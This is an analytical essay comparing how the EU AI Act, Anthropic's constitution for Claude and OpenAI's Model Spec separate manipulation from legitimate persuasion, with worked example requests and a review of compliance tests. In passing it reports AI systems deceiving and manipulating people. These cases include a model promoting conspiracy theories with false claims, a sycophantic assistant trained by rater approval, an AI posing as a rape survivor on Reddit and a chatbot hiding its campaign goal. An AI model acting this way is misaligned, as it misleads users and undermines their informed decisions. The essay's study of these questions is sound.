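If users' ratings reward flattery, developers need another standard for their models, such as a written rule that forbids manipulation but allows persuasion. The EU AI Act contains such a rule, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document describing how their models should behave. The people who write these rules have to answer questions that philosophers have left open, at least well enough for a court to apply the answers or a developer to use them in training.

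### Four conditions in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans anyone from selling or using an AI system in the EU if four conditions hold:

1. The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Its aim or effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group.
3. It does this by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
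4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a company sells herbal tea through a chatbot that poses as a nurse. The chatbot tells a patient to drink the tea instead of taking his blood-pressure tablets, and he stops taking them and has a stroke. This case meets all four conditions of the ban. If the same deception only gets him to buy a €5 box of tea to drink alongside his tablets, the fourth condition isn't met and the ban doesn't apply.

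Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies regardless of technique, but it still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude loneliness from these vulnerabilities because anyone may experience it, though exploiting a lonely person could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

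As the Commission reads "purposefully", a system can break the rule even if nobody meant it to manipulate, for example because it picked up manipulative techniques in training. The word seems to require an intention, which would exempt many AI systems. The Commission's broader reading is close to Klenk's view that manipulation depends on what a system functions to do.

Under the guidelines, lawful persuasion is open about its aims, is accurate, and supports people's ability to weigh the information for themselves. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for "appreciably" or "significant".

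The ban has applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned delays to other parts of the Act and did not change the wording of (a) or (b).

### Manipulation that does little harm

One objection is that the fourth condition allows a lot of manipulation. A shopping assistant that tricked a million customers into spending an extra €5 each would take €5 million without seriously harming any of them. The Act also covers harm to groups, and its preamble mentions harm that builds up over time, but a regulator who relied on this would have to show that many trivial losses add up to a significant one.

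Other laws fill part of the gap. The second and third conditions closely follow a 2005 EU directive on unfair commercial practices, which protects consumers even when the harm isn't significant. The fake nurse would probably break that law even if the patient lost only €5. But the directive covers only dealings between businesses and consumers, so it wouldn't help someone an AI had manipulated into changing their vote or ending a friendship.

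The Act also protects people's decisions, not their beliefs. In Google DeepMind's experiments, manipulative tactics significantly changed some of people's beliefs but none of their actions. A regulator with only those results would struggle to show that the tactics had distorted anyone's behaviour.

There is still a good case for the threshold. Accounts of manipulation vary so much that banning everything that counts as manipulation under any of them would ban helpful default settings. Harm is also often easier to prove than manipulation, and large fines seem excessive for an app that makes people feel slightly guilty about missing a language lesson. But the law therefore covers only seriously harmful manipulation and leaves most of AI's influence on everyday reasoning to other rules.

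### Legitimate means in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's rule restricts the methods Claude may use to influence people, even if nobody is harmed. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, limits Claude to "legitimate epistemic actions" when it tries to change people's beliefs or actions. These include sharing evidence, giving well-reasoned arguments, and appealing to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". Claude may not use techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". Anthropic published the document in January 2026 and uses it in training.

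A true story about a man who stopped his tablets and had a stroke would not count as manipulation if the fear it causes fits the risk, as on Noggle's account. A separate rule against deception also forbids paltering, or misleading people with selective emphasis or technically true statements, which a rule that only banned false statements would allow.

Askell and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This raises the problems with "bypass" again and doesn't specify which means are illegitimate. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, object that the constitution's ethical terms are undefined, and recommend anchoring them in human rights law. That might help with broad questions about freedom of thought, but it seems unlikely to settle when a sad story becomes manipulative. The vagueness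 is partly deliberate, since Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules and accepts that this makes Claude less predictable.

For unclear cases, the constitution treats it as a red flag for manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing" or that it expects would upset the person if they found out.

The constitution also covers help that leaves people reasoning worse. Claude should encourage independent thinking and offer balanced perspectives where relevant, partly because it talks to so many people that pushing its own views could affect society far more than one person doing so. Relying on Claude is fine if the user would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. By this standard, the chatbot that gave Turkish students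 answers during mathematics practice provided the wrong kind of help, because they were there to learn.

The honesty rules apply only to Claude's own sincere assertions. If a user asks for help manipulating someone else, for example by writing a text message that will make his daughter feel guilty about moving away, Claude has to weigh the likely harm against the benefits. Harm therefore matters here much as it does in the AI Act, but without a fixed threshold.

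### Steering and objectivity in OpenAI's Model Spec

The latest version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is dated 29 October 2026 and reorganises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which seems closer to a boost than a nudge.

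The Spec's more specific rules on influence are older. When OpenAI introduced the February 2025 version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, it wanted its models to help users make their own decisions and to avoid "steering users with an agenda". That version also had a rule that models should take an objective point of view. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the core of that rule as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance". In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Mowshowitz lists the same version's rules, including a ban on helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

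Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the October version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and in practice, so the approach to influence has probably not changed much. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, which makes them of little use in difficult cases.

In the 2025 version, objectivity was a default that users and developers could override. The rule on steering was firmer, but it concerned the model's own agenda. It is less clear what the rule forbade when a developer supplied the agenda.

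OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company gives instructions so much weight. If models obeyed only the instructions that OpenAI considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This suggests that a model should debunk a conspiracy theory when a user asks it to, but should not try to change the public's beliefs on its own initiative.

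### The same four requests

Suppose four people each ask an AI system for help. The first believes the moon landings were faked and wants the AI to debunk this belief. The second wants it to use his psychology to make him quit gambling. The third wants only the arguments for lowering the voting age. The fourth works at a clinic and wants a frightening but accurate message about untreated high blood pressure. None of the documents settles all of these cases, so some of the conclusions below are inferences.

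| Request | AI Act | Claude's constitution | Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debunk my belief | Allowed | Allowed, if the choice of evidence doesn't mislead | Allowed, if the choice of evidence doesn't mislead |
| Use my own psychology to make me quit gambling | Allowed, unless it is likely to do serious harm | Open and accurate appeals allowed; tricks doubtful even with consent | Allowed, as help with the user's own goal |
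| Argue one side only | Allowed | Allowed, perhaps with a note that the case is one-sided | Allowed, since the user has overridden the default |
| Write a frightening but accurate health message | Allowed | Allowed, if the fear fits the risk | Allowed |

All three documents would allow an AI to help each of these people, but they differ on how it may do so. Whether an influence is allowed depends mostly on harm under the Act, on the method under the constitution, and on whose goal the influence serves under the Model Spec.

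The rules differ most on the gambler's request. The Commission's guidelines discuss a similar case, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. They conclude that it is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. The constitution would apparently forbid the same chatbot, because subliminal messages clearly bypass rational agency.

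The gambler's consent may not change this. The constitution defines deception as creating false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to, but its definition of manipulation has no exception for consent. Claude could still openly use much of his psychology, for example by showing him what he has lost this year or reminding him of the daughter he said he was quitting for. It could not exaggerate his chances of bankruptcy, even if he had told it to use whatever worked. The Model Spec seems to leave more room for accepting his request as it stands, though its emphasis on human agency is a reason to also teach him how to handle the urge.

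Arguing one side is harmless when the user asked for it. Under the constitution, a persuasive essay isn't a lie because both parties know it doesn't express Claude's own view. This defence fails if a campaign instructs its chatbot to argue one side and voters don't know about the instruction, as with the British policy chatbot that was instructed to conceal its goal. The constitution forbids hidden agendas, but the Model Spec would let the campaign override the chatbot's default of objectivity, provided the chatbot didn't try to manipulate particular people or groups. Article 5 would probably not apply, since it is hard to show that a changed vote caused significant harm.

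The health message could be accurate and still mislead. "Stopping your tablets doubles your risk of a stroke" could be true if the yearly risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, or from 1 in 10 to 2 in 10. If Claude said this to a user, the rule against misleading implications would be a reason to give the actual figures. But here Claude is drafting a message for a clinic to send, so the rules on harm apply instead of the rules on honesty. The strictest of the three documents is therefore less strict about text that one person will use on another than about what Claude itself tells a user.

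The debunking request raises a similar problem. In the earlier example with ten facts, a debunker who mentioned only the seven against the claim left the listener too sure that it was false. The constitution counts selective emphasis as deception if it creates a false impression, which gives Claude a clear reason to mention the other three. The 2025 Model Spec similarly barred models, by default, from misleading users by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. The AI Act would apply only if the omission was likely to cause significant harm.

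### Whether models follow written rules

Anthropic warns in the preface to its constitution that Claude may not always live up to it. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new ways to train them.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For each rule, one language model wrote 20 prompts, the tested model answered them, and a third model judged whether the answers complied. In the main comparison, the judge and the tested model came from the same developer. This is a minimal test, since a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own judge. Anthropic's model complied 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on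 some important rules, including the one against political manipulation.

That last result is uncertain because, with 20 prompts per rule, a measured score of 75 per cent could easily be almost 20 points too high or too low. The judges also applied the rules very literally. One OpenAI rule limited models to generic advice in an emergency, and judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to bring out both good and bad answers, so the scores don't measure how often models break the rules in ordinary use. The models and rules they tested are also older than both current documents.

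The conspiracy experiments offer a more direct test. Anthropic's rule against manipulation is more detailed than OpenAI's, but in these experiments its model was easier to turn to deception. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after the constitution, which bars businesses from having Claude give users false information that could deceive them. Yet the model followed Costello and colleagues' instruction to promote conspiracy theories, often with false claims, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them. Claude may have treated the task as an exercise, but the people reading its replies did not know that.

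How well a model follows a written rule may depend on when the rule is introduced in training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) trained small models on ordinary text with short reflections based on a constitution added to it. Models trained on these reflections from the start followed the constitution better than models given them only towards the end of initial training. The models were tested on picking the one acceptable answer out of four, and the test wasn't specifically about influence. A model could choose the honest answer in such a test and still flatter a user over a long conversation.

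*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes some alternative tests. The simplest check whether a model refuses requests to influence someone. More realistic ones have the model talk to a simulated user over several turns. These seem essential for detecting manipulation, because a guilt trip or a habit of agreeing may not be visible in any single reply.

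### What disclosure can and can't detect

A model can apply the constitution's disclosure test before sending a message, without first deciding which account of manipulation is correct. The test flags both the AI that posed as a rape survivor on Reddit and the assistant that kept mentioning a user's father's stroke because this made her take her tablets. Honest persuaders lose little by following it, since DebunkBot worked about as well when people knew it would try to change their minds.

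But some manipulation is open. The father who used guilt to stop his daughter from visiting New York would have passed the first half of the test, because he was comfortable with her knowing what he was doing. He might have failed the second half, but that half concerns how people would react to finding something out, and his daughter already knew.

Disclosing an influence doesn't always remove its effect either. Default settings still work on people who have been warned about them, and the students who read one side of a legal dispute knew it was only one side but still corrected too little for that. Someone who has agreed to hear a one-sided case may therefore be misled even if no one conceals anything.

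The test also depends on whether the model can accurately report why it responds as it does. An assistant that learned to agree with users because raters liked it might describe its replies as supportive and identify nothing uncomfortable to disclose. The model may be unable to report that its training produced the flattery, but the developer could, which is a reason to apply the test to training methods as well as to messages.

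How people react to an attempt to influence them depends heavily on how it is described. Few would be upset by "I told you about this man because his case is like yours," but many might be upset by "I told you about him because this story got more people like you to renew their prescriptions than any other we tried." Both explanations could be true of the same message, so a useful disclosure would have to include how the system chose the message and what it left out.

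Honest influence can also upset people. A man who believes the moon landings were faked may be angry to learn that his sister sent him to a debunking chatbot, even if it gave him only good evidence. He may object to her going behind his back, as in Tsai's example of the unwelcome email, and not to the chatbot's methods. So it makes sense to treat a bad reaction as a warning sign of manipulation, not as proof.

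Asking users afterwards whether they mind is also not enough, because successful manipulation may leave people content, like the participants who thought a sycophantic chatbot was unbiased. It would be better to describe the method to people who have not yet talked to the system and ask whether they would accept it.
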